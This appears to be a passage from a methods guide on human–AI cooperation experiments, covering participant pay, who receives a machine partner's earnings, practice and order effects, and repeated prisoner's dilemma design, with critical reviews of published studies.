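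For this reason, Kovach and colleagues told participants only that truthful reports would maximise their chance of winning and let them read the details after the experiment. The statement is true, but participants who report truthfully do so because they trust the researchers, since the formula itself gives them little reason to be precise. A report that is off by 10 percentage points lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, or 6 cents of a $6 prize. Any given report has a 1 in 320 chance of counting, so the expected loss is about a fiftieth of a cent.

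Paying participants for both their play and their stated beliefs may also distort the beliefs they report. A participant who cooperates but fears that the partner will defect can understate the chance of cooperation, and would then probably win the prize for the belief report if the partner does defect. Researchers can remove this motive by randomly choosing whether to pay for the game or for the belief report.

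### Whether the money matters

*Experimental Economics* considers only studies with incentives, and an early textbook by Davis and Holt called the lack of performance-based incentives a "fatal error". The evidence Gneezy collects is more mixed. Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies that varied incentives and most often found no effect on average performance. Of the 186 studies Hertwig and Ortmann reviewed, only ten compared paid with unpaid participants, and five of these found no significant main effect. Bonner and colleagues found that incentives improved performance in about half of the studies they reviewed.

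Paying participants reduces the variation in their behaviour more reliably than it changes their average performance. Camerer and Hogarth found that incentives moved results closer to the best possible answer, even in studies where the average did not change. If pay reduced the standard deviation of scores from 40 points to 30, researchers could estimate the difference between agents A and B just as precisely with 44% fewer participants.

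The effect of money also depends on the task. Camerer and Hogarth found the largest effects in judgement and decision-making, where extra attention can help. However, when Enke and colleagues offered people in a Nairobi laboratory more than a month's pay for avoiding common reasoning errors, participants took 40% longer to respond and performed only slightly better, if at all. In games about dividing money, people give away a little less when the money is real, but the size of the stakes has little effect within the usual laboratory range.

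Small payments can reduce effort, which economists call crowding out. In an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, people who earned a small amount for their performance on intelligence test questions did worse than those who earned nothing for it. One explanation is that people take low pay as a sign that the task is unimportant. Smith expected people's interest in a task for its own sake to be weak and short-lived, but Gneezy thinks it can be strong when the task is engaging. Overcooked began as a commercial video game, so a 3-cent bonus could plausibly do more harm than good, although the studies Gneezy cites did not test this.

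Very large payments can also make people perform worse. Ariely and colleagues found this effect, known as choking under pressure, on tasks that required memory, creativity or motor skill. Steering a cook takes motor skill, but ten cents a soup is very unlikely to cause choking. A bonus that depends entirely on one final delivery is more likely to.

Gneezy recommends keeping incentives as the standard but paying only for the main behaviour when a payment rule for side measures would confuse participants. This is sensible for most experiments with AI partners. Researchers comparing scores need to pay for performance, because scores depend on effort. They don't need to tie pay to answers about trust, and they couldn't reward truthful answers anyway, because they can't check how much a participant trusts an agent.

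### How researchers pay people who work with AI

Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with help from an AI. They covered work up to November 2023 and excluded games, so their figures describe pay in a neighbouring field, not in Overcooked research. Of the 97 papers, 52 mentioned a bonus, usually for accuracy, and eight did not mention pay. Researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts. Only 12 papers discussed how incentives might have affected the results.

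The few studies that varied the incentives had different results. One found that rewards affected how much people over-relied on the AI, while another found that the amount at stake did not change participants' trust in it. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different tasks and measured different outcomes, but they give little guidance on how much to pay participants in a new study.

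Only five papers discussed how the researchers explained the payment to participants. In one, participants had to answer a question about the reward before they could start. In another, the researchers promised a $2 bonus to "at least the top 50%" of participants, based on how thorough their work was, and then paid it to everyone. The promise was literally true, but it probably made participants think they were competing.

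Kaur and colleagues propose that researchers first decide which behaviour they want to encourage, then set the base pay and the bonus, ask participants what they thought of the pay, and consider how it may have affected the results. They also show how a bonus can interfere with a measurement. In a study of whether people know when to rely on an AI, researchers could pay extra for correct answers when the AI is wrong. Kaur and colleagues advise against this because it would encourage people to distrust the AI, and distrust is part of what the study measures. Similarly, participants paid for every onion they handed to an Overcooked agent would hand over more onions, whether or not this helped.

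### Pay for agents A and B

The team pays each participant $5 for taking part and 10 cents for every soup the pair delivers, with no cap or target. The rate is the same with A, B and the idle cook, and every episode counts toward the payment. Someone who played ten episodes and averaged five soups per episode would earn another $5. The team doesn't pay for handovers, because it wants to see how often people hand things over when their only goal is to deliver soup.

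Participants aren't paid for their answers on the 14-item cooperativity scale, but their choice of partner can affect their pay. After the ratings, they rank A, B and the idle cook. The team draws two of the three, and the one the participant ranked higher joins one final game at 50 cents a soup. Including the idle cook shows whether anyone considers an agent worse than no help. The higher rate gives participants a reason to rank carefully, because each soup a partner adds to the final score earns them another 50 cents.

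The team adds this paragraph to the instructions:

> You will receive $5 for taking part, plus 10 cents for every soup that you and the other cook deliver, no matter which of you carries it to the counter. There is no upper limit. At the end, you will rank the cooks you have played with. We will pick two of them at random, and you will play one more game with the one you ranked higher. In that game, you will earn 50 cents for every soup.

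Before the first game, participants must also say how much they earn when the other cook delivers a soup. Anyone who answers "nothing" rereads the instructions, since they might otherwise compete with the agent for deliveries. The team doesn't pay participants for their beliefs, because they already know that both partners are AIs.

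## Who receives the machine's earnings

When two people play a game for money, the payoff table determines what each takes home. The table also assigns points to a machine player, but a program has no use for money, so researchers have to decide whether a person, an organisation or nobody receives its earnings. Their decision can change how people play even if the machine's moves and the participant's pay stay the same.

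### How the recipient changes the game

Suppose a player values their own payoff plus *a* times the partner's. A selfish player has *a* = 0, and someone who cares half as much about the partner's money as about their own has *a* = 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma from the introduction, the player then compares these values:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 30 + 30*a* | 0 + 37*a* |
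| **Player defects** | 37 + 0*a* | 17 + 17*a* |

If the partner cooperates, a player who defects gains 7 points and her partner loses 30. Cooperating is at least as good for her when 30*a* ≥ 7, where *a* is the weight she gives her partner's points, so *a* must be at least 7/30, or about 0.23. If the partner defects, she loses 17 points by cooperating and her partner gains 20, so *a* must be at least 17/20, or 0.85. A player with *a* = 0.5 would therefore cooperate with someone sure to cooperate but not with someone sure to defect. If she is unsure what her partner will do, she cooperates when she thinks the chance of cooperation is at least 7/15, or about 47%.

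Suppose a machine that makes the same moves replaces her partner, and nobody receives its money. She may care about other people as much as before, but her choice no longer affects anyone else's earnings. Her *a* falls to zero, and she defects whatever she expects the machine to do. Researchers could mistake this for a dislike of machines, when she defects only because giving up 7 points would no longer benefit anyone. People who want the largest total payout would also switch to defecting. Between two people, mutual cooperation pays out 60 points and exploiting a cooperator pays out 37, but with an unpaid machine the totals are 30 and 37.

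The recipient matters less when the same partners meet repeatedly, because even a selfish player can then gain from cooperating. Against a partner who plays grim trigger, a player with *a* = 0.1 has a reason to cooperate if the chance of another round is at least about 22%, compared with 35% for a selfish player. Above 35%, both do, so the recipient should matter most in one-off games and short repeated games.

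Economists have used unpaid computer partners to remove concern for others as a motive. March describes a line of research, begun by Houser and Kurzban, on public good games, in which each player can keep money or contribute it to a fund that benefits the whole group. People contributed about half as much when the other players were computers, which suggested that about half of ordinary contributions came from confusion about the game rather than generosity. This inference works only if no other participant receives the computers' earnings. Even then, March points out, the experimenter keeps the money, so participants could be giving to the experimenter, a possibility researchers have largely ignored. Researchers who use this set-up to study people's willingness to cooperate with machines remove concern for others, which is part of what they want to measure.

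### An experiment that varied only the recipient

In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) sorted the instructions of 160 behavioural studies by what participants were told about the machine's earnings. In 132 studies, participants were told nothing about them. Only nine studies passed the earnings to a person. The recipient was the program's author in two studies and a token player in the other seven. A token player is a real person who receives the machine's earnings but has no part in the game.

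One online experiment then tested all of these arrangements with 1,198 people in the United States, of whom 899 made decisions and the rest only received money. Each decision maker played 30 rounds of one of two games, and one round counted for payment. In the dictator game, the decision maker chose between two ways of dividing money with a passive partner, one of which was better for the decision maker. In the reciprocity game, the partner moved first and either took a fixed outcome or let the decision maker choose between two divisions. Letting the decision maker choose was kind or unkind, depending on the fixed outcome the partner had passed up. The machine's first moves imitated those of people.

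The table shows how many of the 160 studies used each arrangement and how often participants in the experiment chose the less selfish division, with both games combined.

| Who received the partner's money | Earlier studies | Less selfish choices |
|---|---|---|
| A human partner | – | 29.9% |
| Token player behind a machine | 7 | 24.3% |
| Programmer behind a machine | 2 | 23.5% |
| The machine itself | 14 | 13.4% |
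| Nobody | 5 | 9.4% |
| Participants not told | 132 | 14.5% |

People shared less with a machine than with a human partner in every treatment, but the size of the gap depended on what they were told about who received the machine's earnings. When participants were told nothing, as is usual practice, the gap was 15.5 percentage points. When they knew that a person, called a token player, would get the money, the gap was 5.6 points, nearly two-thirds smaller. *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, a project summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that in the dictator game alone, having a token player almost doubled people's willingness to share compared with giving no information.

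The reciprocity game measures how people respond to a partner's earlier move. A kind move by a human partner increased the weight that participants gave to the partner's payoff. Von Schenk and colleagues found no difference in this effect between human partners and machines whose earnings went to a person. Reciprocity disappeared when no person received the machine's earnings, or when participants weren't told whether anyone did.

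They also estimated how much weight people give to a partner's payoff, which can be roughly compared with the thresholds in the prisoner's dilemma. Converted to *a*, the average weight for participants who were ahead of their partner was 0.54 with a human partner, about 0.32 with a token player or programmer, and at most 0.05 in the other three treatments. The threshold for cooperating with a cooperator is 0.23. An average participant who expected a machine to cooperate would therefore cooperate if a person received its money and defect if nobody did. When participants were behind, the weight was close to zero with every kind of partner, far below the 0.85 needed to cooperate with a defector. The estimates come from games with different payoffs and average over people who differed widely, so they illustrate the problem but can't be used to predict cooperation rates.

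A statistical analysis that sorted participants into three types gives a harsher picture. It classed 11% of those with a human partner as "spiteful", meaning they wanted to be ahead, but 55% of those who knew that nobody received the machine's money. Since participants were assigned at random, the two groups should have contained about the same mix of people. "Spiteful" is also an odd word for someone who reduces a machine's earnings when no one loses money.

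### What people assume when nobody tells them

Participants who were not told what happened to the machine's earnings shared about as little as those who were told that the machine kept them. When asked after the game where they thought the money went, 41.9% of the participants who had not been told said it was not paid out, and 3.8% said the experimenter kept it. Another 150 people read the same instructions and answered the same question without playing. Of these, 18.2% thought the money was not paid out, and 21.4% thought the experimenter kept it.

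Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people form these beliefs in a self-serving way. Players had a motive to believe that their selfish choices cost nobody anything, while people who only read the instructions did not. The comparison supports this conclusion, but the players reported their beliefs after making 30 decisions. Some may have chosen selfishly because they believed the money went to nobody, while others may have adopted this belief afterwards as an excuse.

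Participants who aren't told who receives the machine's earnings make their own assumptions, and these probably differ between a game where generosity is expensive and one where it is cheap. If so, changing the payoffs could alter both the cost of cooperating and what participants believe about the recipient.

Failing to tell participants who receives the machine's earnings can also affect studies designed to separate a partner's type from its behaviour. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, had 1,847 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, some with other people and some with an algorithm that copied human play. They attribute the lower cooperation with the algorithm to its being a machine, since it behaved nearly the same as the human partners. But the recipient of the partner's earnings also changed, because the algorithm's earnings stayed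 in the research budget, and the instructions didn't mention them. In the shorter supergames, 47% of people cooperated in the first round with a human and 28% with the algorithm, a gap of 19 percentage points. In the longest ones, where a selfish player has more reason to cooperate, the gap was 11 points. The lack of a recipient could produce this pattern, although the change in the gap was not statistically significant.

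However, giving a machine's earnings to a person does not make participants treat the machine like a human partner. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, a difference remained even with a token player, perhaps because people feel more distant from someone they can only reach through a machine. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports a similar result for AI that acts on a person's behalf. When the other person had deliberately delegated the decision to an AI, participants' choices produced a payoff index of 0.63, compared with 0.71 when they dealt with the person directly.

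### When a robot shares the team's pay

Who receives the machine's earnings can also affect how hard people work. *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, 2019), the assembly-line experiment mentioned earlier in which an algorithm replaced one of three workers, compared two ways of paying workers. They copied coloured patterns onto a grid and generated one cent for each correct cell. Under the piece rate, they earned what they produced. Under team pay, each received a third of what all three produced, including the algorithm's output. Each of the four treatments had 48 human workers.

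Under team pay, a worker who produces another 10 cents keeps 3.3 cents. In an all-human team, the other 6.7 cents go to two people. If a robot replaces one of them, only 3.3 cents go to another person. For a worker who values each cent paid to another person at 0.3 cents (*a* = 0.3), the extra output is worth 3.3 + 0.3 × 6.7 = 5.3 cents in the all-human team and 3.3 + 0.3 × 3.3 = 4.3 cents in the team with a robot. Corgnet and colleagues also assume in their model that workers care about the pay of human colleagues but not about a robot's.

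With a robot in the team, people produced 9.6 cents less per five-minute period under team pay and 7.5 cents less under the piece rate. These losses are small, since a worker who made no mistakes could produce about 368 cents. Only the combined estimate, 8.3 cents, was significant at the 5% level. The difference of about 2 cents between the two pay schemes is well within the margin of error, although *Peer effects in an automated world* (2023), the published version of the study, stresses that the loss was greater under team pay.

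The more detailed results fit the idea that it matters who receives the earnings, but they are not conclusive. Under team pay, workers who had made generous choices in a separate test produced 15.8 cents less when a robot was present. Less generous workers produced 6 cents less, but this estimate is so imprecise that the two groups may not differ. Under the piece rate, where nobody could affect anyone else's pay, workers who disliked earning less than others produced 18.6 cents less with a robot. They may not have cared about keeping up with a machine's earnings.

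The largest effect depended on whether the next worker in the line, who could see a person's output, was a human or the robot. In teams with a robot, the person in the middle position produced 35 cents more under team pay when the next worker was human. Under the piece rate, the difference was only 5 cents and not significant. People seem to work harder when someone who shares their pay can see what they do. But when the last worker was human, the first was the robot, so who worked before the middle person could also have contributed to the difference. Paying the robot's third of the team pay to a token player who couldn't watch the work would show how much of the effect comes from the money alone.

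### Choosing a recipient

Researchers who want to compare human and machine partners should make the recipient of the partner's earnings as similar as possible in both conditions. If they want to remove concern for the partner, they should make the recipients as different as possible.

| Recipient | Suited to | What participants need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Token player | Comparing human and machine partners in a social dilemma | A real person receives the money but makes no decisions |
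| Charity | Studying generosity through a machine | Which charity receives the money, and how much per point |
| Experimenter | Machines that earn money for an owner | The money stays with the researchers |
| Nobody (fictitious points) | Removing concern for the partner's earnings | The machine's points are worth no money |

A token player is the best choice for most social dilemmas, but costs more because the researchers must recruit and pay another person. They can save money by recruiting one token player for every ten participants and paying that person according to one randomly drawn game. But if all ten participants are still paid for their own games, each has only a one-in-ten chance of affecting the token player's earnings, so cooperating with a cooperator requires an *a* of at least 2.3 instead of 0.23. The researchers can avoid this by using the same draw to pay the participant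 and the token player.

A token player also can't be held responsible for the machine's moves, so someone who defects to punish the machine takes money from a bystander. The results from the reciprocity game suggest that people don't treat the two cases very differently, but a longer game with more opportunities to retaliate might give a different result.

Paying the machine's earnings to a charity is easier than paying them to a token player, but a charity is a worse substitute for a human partner. Von Schenk and colleagues didn't test paying a charity. Some participants may value a dollar for a children's hospital more than a dollar for themselves, and would then cooperate even with a machine that always defects. Others may dislike the charity. Researchers who use a charity can also send it the human partner's earnings in the comparison group, but they would then no longer be studying an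 ordinary game between two people.

Letting the experimenter keep the money costs nothing, but how the researchers describe this matters. In the programmer treatment, the programmer was one of the researchers and put the money into the research budget. Money that nobody receives presumably stays in the budget too. Yet participants made the less selfish choice 23.5% of the time when the programmer received the money and 9.4% when nobody did. "The programmer receives the money" was accurate, but participants may have imagined someone being paid for their work. Saying that the money returns to the research budget would be clearer. Some participants may still share to please the researchers, and others may see no reason to subsidise a university.

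Researchers can also promise to spend the money on the machine. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, participants heard that a robot's earnings would fund its development. This gives the robot a plausible use for money, but researchers have to keep the promise. Telling people only that the machine "earns" the money is vaguer. In a survey that von Schenk and colleagues cite, people rated the idea that machines need or desire money at an average of 26 out of 100, compared with 83 for humans.

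Fictitious points are suitable for studying whether people can predict a machine's moves or learn to exploit it, but they are a poor basis for claims that people are less fair to machines, because unfairness then harms no one. Researchers should tell participants who, if anyone, receives the machine's earnings before the first decision, and include this in the comprehension check. If researchers are unsure how much the recipient matters, they can run the machine condition twice, once with a token player who receives the earnings and once with fictitious points.

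### When both players receive the same score

In a common-payoff game such as Overcooked, who receives the machine's earnings rarely affects which moves are best. If a pair scores *s* and a participant gives weight *a* to the partner's earnings, the participant values that score at *s* + *as*, or (1 + *a*)*s*. The same moves maximize *s* and (1 + *a*)*s*, so generous and selfish participants both want the highest score.

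The recipient matters again when the task takes effort, as it did on the assembly line. Suppose a soup earns each cook 10 cents and a participant has *a* = 0.3. Another soup is worth 13 cents to her with a human partner, or with an AI whose share goes to a token player, but only 10 cents with an unpaid AI. She may try harder with the human than with the unpaid AI, and the researchers could mistake the extra soups for better coordination. The recipient also matters if the cooks earn money only for their own deliveries. Grabbing a finished soup from the other cook then takes money from a person only if a person receives that cook's earnings.

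Neither problem affects the comparison between agents A and B, since both are unpaid AIs and the participant earns 10 cents for every soup, whoever delivers it. The team therefore doesn't need token players. It adds one sentence to the payment instructions: "The AIs are not paid, and nobody receives money on their behalf." If the team later adds human pairs to find out whether A is as good a partner as a person, it should recruit a token player for each game with A, pay that person 10 cents a soup, and change the sentence to say so.

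## Rounds, practice and learning

People who have just started playing Overcooked may score badly even with a good agent because they press the wrong keys. If they do better ten minutes later, they may have learned the controls, the game (such as when passing onions across a counter saves time), or their partner's habits (such as ignoring onions left on the counter). Knowing the controls and the game helps with any partner, but knowing one agent's habits may be useless with another. Researchers therefore have to decide how much of each kind of learning should happen before they start measuring.

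### What zero-shot coordination allows

Zero-shot coordination means playing well with a partner never met in training, without practicing together first. Participants may still learn the controls, the rules and the layout beforehand. The agents have had far more practice than that. Two of the agents in the *CooT* study trained for 10 million time steps, equal to 25,000 games of the length that Carroll and colleagues used. If the people who play with such agents can barely control their characters, the score mostly measures that skill rather than cooperation.

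If participants practice alone first, their score in the first episode with an agent is the zero-shot result. That score still reflects a little learning about the partner, because people can notice a partner's habits within a minute, and scores from later episodes reflect more. In the larger Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues, participants played a practice game with each agent. This was reasonable for measuring preferences, but it means the scores from the games that followed are not zero-shot.

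Some agents also learn about the person. The agent in *CooT* keeps its last five episodes with a partner in memory and uses them to choose its moves. With artificial partners, its scores rose over the first 15 episodes. In the human study, participants played eight consecutive rounds with each of four agents, so the CooT agent's memory was full only in the last three. It averaged 63.5 points, compared with 53.0 for the next best agent, but an average over eight rounds doesn't separate the effect of adapting from the rest of that lead. For such agents, researchers should report the first and last rounds separately and clear the agent's memory before each new participant.

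### Twenty episodes with the same partner

An experiment with only one episode can't measure most of what people learn in a session. In the Overcooked study by McDonald and Gonzalez, people played 20 episodes. The study used the Cramped Room layout and an agent trained by self-play, which delivered about 7.5 dishes per episode when paired with a copy of itself. The researchers recruited 29 people to play with the agent and 20 pairs of people to play with each other. They dropped participants who were inactive at least 97.5% of the time or who left the page for 90% of an episode, which left 23 people playing with the agent and 18 human pairs.

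The human pairs improved over the session, while the pairs with the agent stayed level and the people in them took over more of the deliveries.

A single-episode test would have measured the human pairs at their worst, when both players were beginners who had just met, and compared them with pairs in which one player was already an expert. The agent would have looked better, relative to a human partner, than it did later. The test would also have missed the change in who delivered the dishes. Effects can even reverse with experience, as they did within a few rounds in the auction described earlier.

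McDonald and Gonzalez think the human pairs improved because they gradually developed shared strategies. That is plausible, but a human pair also has two people learning the controls, while a pair with an agent has only one. Researchers could separate the explanations by giving everyone a new human partner after episode 10. The size of any drop in scores would show how much people had learned about each other, and no drop would mean they had mostly learned the controls and the game. *CooT* tested its agent with a similar switch between artificial partners, and the agent needed between one and six episodes to recover.

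Level scores are harder to interpret than rising ones, because they aren't evidence that people have finished learning. As the introduction explained, the agent in the Overcooked study may have hidden people's progress. In another study by McDonald and Gonzalez, participants played 30 points of a fast volleyball game. Rallies hardly got longer, whether people played an agent or each other, and the researchers think the game was too difficult to learn in that time.

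Because of the simulated waiting room, some participants may have realised only during the session that they were playing with a program. If they then started delivering more dishes themselves, they may have been reacting to this discovery instead of learning how the agent plays. The questionnaire about their partner came after episode 20, so it can't show when they realised.

### When everyone plays with both agents

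Practice can distort a within-subjects comparison even if it helps equally with both agents. Suppose people who start with agent A score 90 points with it and people who start with agent B score 80, so A's true advantage is 10 points. Practice adds 15 points to the score with whichever agent comes second.

| Order | Score with A | Score with B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 90 | 95 | −5 |
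| B first | 105 | 80 | +25 |

If equal numbers of participants play in each order, the average difference is the correct 10 points. If a computer tosses a coin for each of 32 participants, it may put 20 in the group that meets A first and 12 in the other. The average is then (20 × −5 + 12 × 25)/32 = 6.25 points, which understates A's advantage by more than a third. A split at least this uneven happens about one time in five.

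Counterbalancing prevents this by fixing the number of participants in each order in advance. With two agents, half the participants start with each. Four agents have 24 possible orders, but four are enough to put each agent in every position once and directly after every other agent once: 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2. The *CooT* study, which reports a random order, had 36 participants and could have assigned nine to each of these orders.

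Counterbalancing works only if people gain as much from practising with A as with B. Suppose practising with A adds 15 points to people's later score with B, because A teaches them to use the counter, but practising with B adds only 5 points to their later score with A. Those who use A first still show a difference of −5, but those who use B first now show 95 − 80 = +15. The average is 5 points, half of A's true advantage, even though the groups are equal. In general, the result is wrong by half the difference between the two practice gains. Economists and psychologists call this a carry-over effect.

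Researchers can look for unequal carry-over by adding up each person's two scores and comparing the totals between the two orders. In the table, both orders total 185 points. With unequal practice gains, the totals are 185 for people who meet A first and 175 for people who meet B first. But this check compares different people, so in a small study it can easily miss a carry-over effect large enough to matter.

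In prisoner's dilemma experiments, people's choices with a new partner depend partly on how earlier partners played. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had students play many supergames, each with a randomly chosen partner. Students were 7 to 34 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, depending on the version of the game. The new partner was usually someone else, so students seem to have drawn conclusions about the whole group. Someone who has just played with an uncooperative agent may likewise be wary of the next one. Anwar and Georgalos cite work by Harrell and Traeger in which playing with bots affected later games between people.

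Economists have discarded data because of such effects. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, pooled 157,170 choices from 15 papers. If an experiment changed the conditions partway through, the survey used only the choices before the first change, to avoid "contamination".

A between-subjects design is the only safe choice when the first condition changes participants in a way that researchers can't undo. People who have learned that their partner was an AI can't unlearn it. Those who have discussed strategy with a chatbot will remember the conversation when they play without chat, which is a good reason for Anwar and Georgalos's between-subjects design. A between-subjects design is also necessary for studying people's first encounter with any AI partner, because each participant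 has only one first encounter.

### How a repeated dilemma should end

In a social dilemma, people's choices also depend on how many rounds they think are left. If they know there are ten rounds, selfish players have no reason to cooperate in the tenth, because their partner can't retaliate afterwards. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same argument applies back to the first. Real participants don't usually reason that far back, but cooperation typically collapses near a known end.

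The usual remedy, which Roth and Murnighan introduced in 1978, is to let chance decide after each round whether there will be another, so participants never know that they are in the last round. With a continuation probability δ, a supergame lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so a probability of 0.8 gives five. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) compared games with a random ending to games with a fixed length equal to their average. People cooperated significantly more when the ending was random.

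Supergames that end at random vary widely in length. With a 0.8 chance of continuing after each round, a fifth of them end after one round and about a tenth last more than ten. In most versions of the game that Dal Bó and Fréchette tested, students were more likely to cooperate in the first round of a supergame after a long supergame than after a short one. If one condition happens to get longer supergames, researchers could mistake the effect of length for an effect of the partner. Anwar and Georgalos avoided this by drawing one set of lengths in advance and using it in every session. Their seven supergames totaled 30 rounds, with only ten in the last three supergames.

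As the introduction showed, a selfish player in that experiment has a reason to cooperate with a partner who plays grim trigger if the continuation probability is at least 7/20. But she can't be sure her partner will play it. The next table shows how many points she can expect from a supergame that lasts five rounds on average.

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
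| **She plays grim trigger** | 150 | 68 |
| **She always defects** | 105 | 85 |

Grim trigger earns her 45 more points than defection with a cooperative partner and 17 fewer with a defector. It is the better choice if she thinks the chance of a cooperative partner is at least 17/(17 + 45), or 27%. If the continuation probability were 0.65 instead of 0.8, that threshold would be 50%. Economists call cooperation risk dominant when it is the better choice even if the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. This condition is useful for designing experiments with machines, because participants may have little idea how a machine will play.

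### Fixed and changing partners

Economists usually keep partners together within a supergame and change them afterwards, so that each supergame is a fresh start. Changing partners after every round can reduce cooperation. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones. Among the language models that played the same game, the largest fall was five percentage points, and some models cooperated more with shuffled partners. Simulated participants would therefore be a poor way to test whether a matching rule matters.

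What counts as a new partner is less clear when the partner is a program. Anwar and Georgalos restarted their chatbot before each supergame, with no memory of earlier ones, but participants remembered those games and faced the same program seven times. If human partners change between supergames, participants can learn only how people in the session tend to play, whereas with an AI they can learn the habits of a single program. Any change in the gap between human and AI partners may partly reflect this difference.

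### What experience does to cooperation

Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment shows why one supergame is rarely enough. They had 266 students at New York University play between 23 and 77 supergames each, varying the continuation probability and the reward for mutual cooperation. The table shows how often students cooperated in the first round of a supergame, both at the start of the session and after more than 110 rounds.

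| For a selfish player, cooperation | First 10 rounds | Rounds 111–120 |
|---|---|---|
| Never pays | 29% | 6% |
| Can pay, but is not risk dominant | 31% | 22% |
| Is risk dominant | 47% | 71% |

Cooperation rates differed between conditions by at most 18 percentage points at the start and by 65 later on. Students learned to defect where cooperation didn't pay. On average, they learned to cooperate where it was risk dominant, meaning that it paid even when they were unsure what their partner would do, but cooperation fell in three of those nine sessions.

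Dal Bó and Fréchette found the same pattern in their survey, across 2,415 participants. They estimated that raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 would increase first-round cooperation by about 13 percentage points in the first supergame, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth, although fewer experiments lasted that long. In Roth and Murnighan's original experiment, people played only one supergame per condition, against a pre-programmed opponent, and cooperation rose by only 17 points. Participants had not had time to learn what repetition was worth, but early reviewers concluded that repetition had little effect.

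Experiments that compare human and machine partners can go wrong in the same way. A difference in cooperation between the two in the first supergame shows what people expect of machines before they have played with one, while a difference after many supergames shows how they treat a machine they know. Researchers should report both, since a difference that disappears after a few games has different implications from one that lasts.

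### Seven supergames with a chatbot

Anwar and Georgalos provide the most detailed evidence so far on how people's cooperation with a language model develops over repeated supergames. One group played without chat, another could chat with GPT-5.2 for three minutes before each supergame, and a third could chat with it before every round. A fourth group chatted with another person before every round. At the end, the researchers picked one supergame at random and paid participants 8 pence for each point they had earned in it. The table shows the share of rounds in which participants cooperated and the share in which both players did.

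| Partner and chat | Participants | Participant cooperated | Both cooperated, supergames 1–3 | Both cooperated, supergames 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 49% | 34% | 52% |
| AI, one chat per supergame | 72 | 84% | 79% | 83% |
| AI, chat every round | 54 | 85% | 83% | 82% |
| Human, chat every round | 54 | 76% | 65% | 70% |

Once participants had chatted with the AI, further chats added almost nothing. The gap in joint cooperation between the one-chat and no-chat groups fell from 45 points in the first three supergames to 30 in the last three, because the no-chat group was catching up. This suggests that the effect of chatting fades with experience, although Anwar and Georgalos write that it does not. Seven supergames are few by the standards of Dal Bó and Fréchette, and nobody knows how much further the gap would have closed with more.

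The chat may have partly substituted for experience. Before almost every supergame with a single chat, the AI stated a rule for how it would respond to the participant's choices. Participants who couldn't chat had to learn by playing that the AI nearly always opened with cooperation and that it retaliated. In supergames without chat where cooperation broke down, the participant was the first to defect 99.6% of the time, and the AI then defected for an average of 2.4 rounds. Given the payoffs, a selfish participant who knew all this would have done better to cooperate. Much of the defection among participants who couldn't chat may therefore reflect wrong expectations about the AI rather than indifference to it.

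### Whether the gap between AI and human partners shrinks

With chat before every round, participants cooperated 8.4 percentage points more with the AI than with a person (p = 0.051). In the last three supergames, the difference was 3.0 points (p = 0.56). This suggests that the gap shrinks with experience, but the 95% confidence interval for the later estimate, calculated from its p-value, runs from about −7 to +13 points, so the gap may not have changed.

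The result also depends on the measure. The gap in joint cooperation shrank less and stayed larger, falling from 17.5 points in the first three supergames to 12.4 in the last three. Joint cooperation is higher with the AI partly because the AI rarely defects first. Participants' own choices are a better measure of how they treat their partner, although after the first round these choices also depend on what the partner has done. In the first round alone, participants cooperated 6 points more with the AI.

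Many experiments have found a machine penalty, meaning that people cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that there is no sign of this penalty once people can communicate. Their data support this for GPT-5.2, apart from the differences in laboratory and chat time mentioned earlier. The data don't show that chat removed a penalty, because no group played with a human partner without chat. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, people without chat cooperated with each other in 26% of rounds, far less than the 49% with the AI. But that experiment misreported players' choices 10% of the time, which makes cooperation riskier, so its result can't substitute for the missing group.

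### The strategies people used

Anwar and Georgalos estimated which mix of six rules best explained participants' choices, assuming that each person used one rule with occasional mistakes. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. The two rules combined in the bottom row also respond to what the partner does.

| Rule | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
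|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Two other rules | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

They conclude that people reciprocate with humans but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. The first claim is better supported than the second. Tit-for-tat was clearly more common with human partners, but the difference in unconditional cooperation was not significant at the 5% level. More than half of the participants who chatted with the AI every round still used a conditional rule.

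The rules are also hard to tell apart when everyone cooperates. Someone who always cooperates and someone who plays grim trigger make the same choices until a player defects. Anwar and Georgalos point out that only 16% of rounds came after a defection in the groups that chatted with the AI, compared with 47% in the group without chat. Researchers who want to identify strategies could use an AI that occasionally defects on a schedule, and tell participants that it may do so.

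The abstract also reports that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only half the time. However, the threat figure comes from 108 cases in the group that chatted with the AI every round, and it combines participants' threats with the AI's. Participants in that group made only about 14 threats, while the AI made more than 500, so the figure mainly describes how GPT-5.2 behaved. Researchers who analyse conversations with an AI should report results for the human and the AI separately.

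### Practice and episodes for agents A and B

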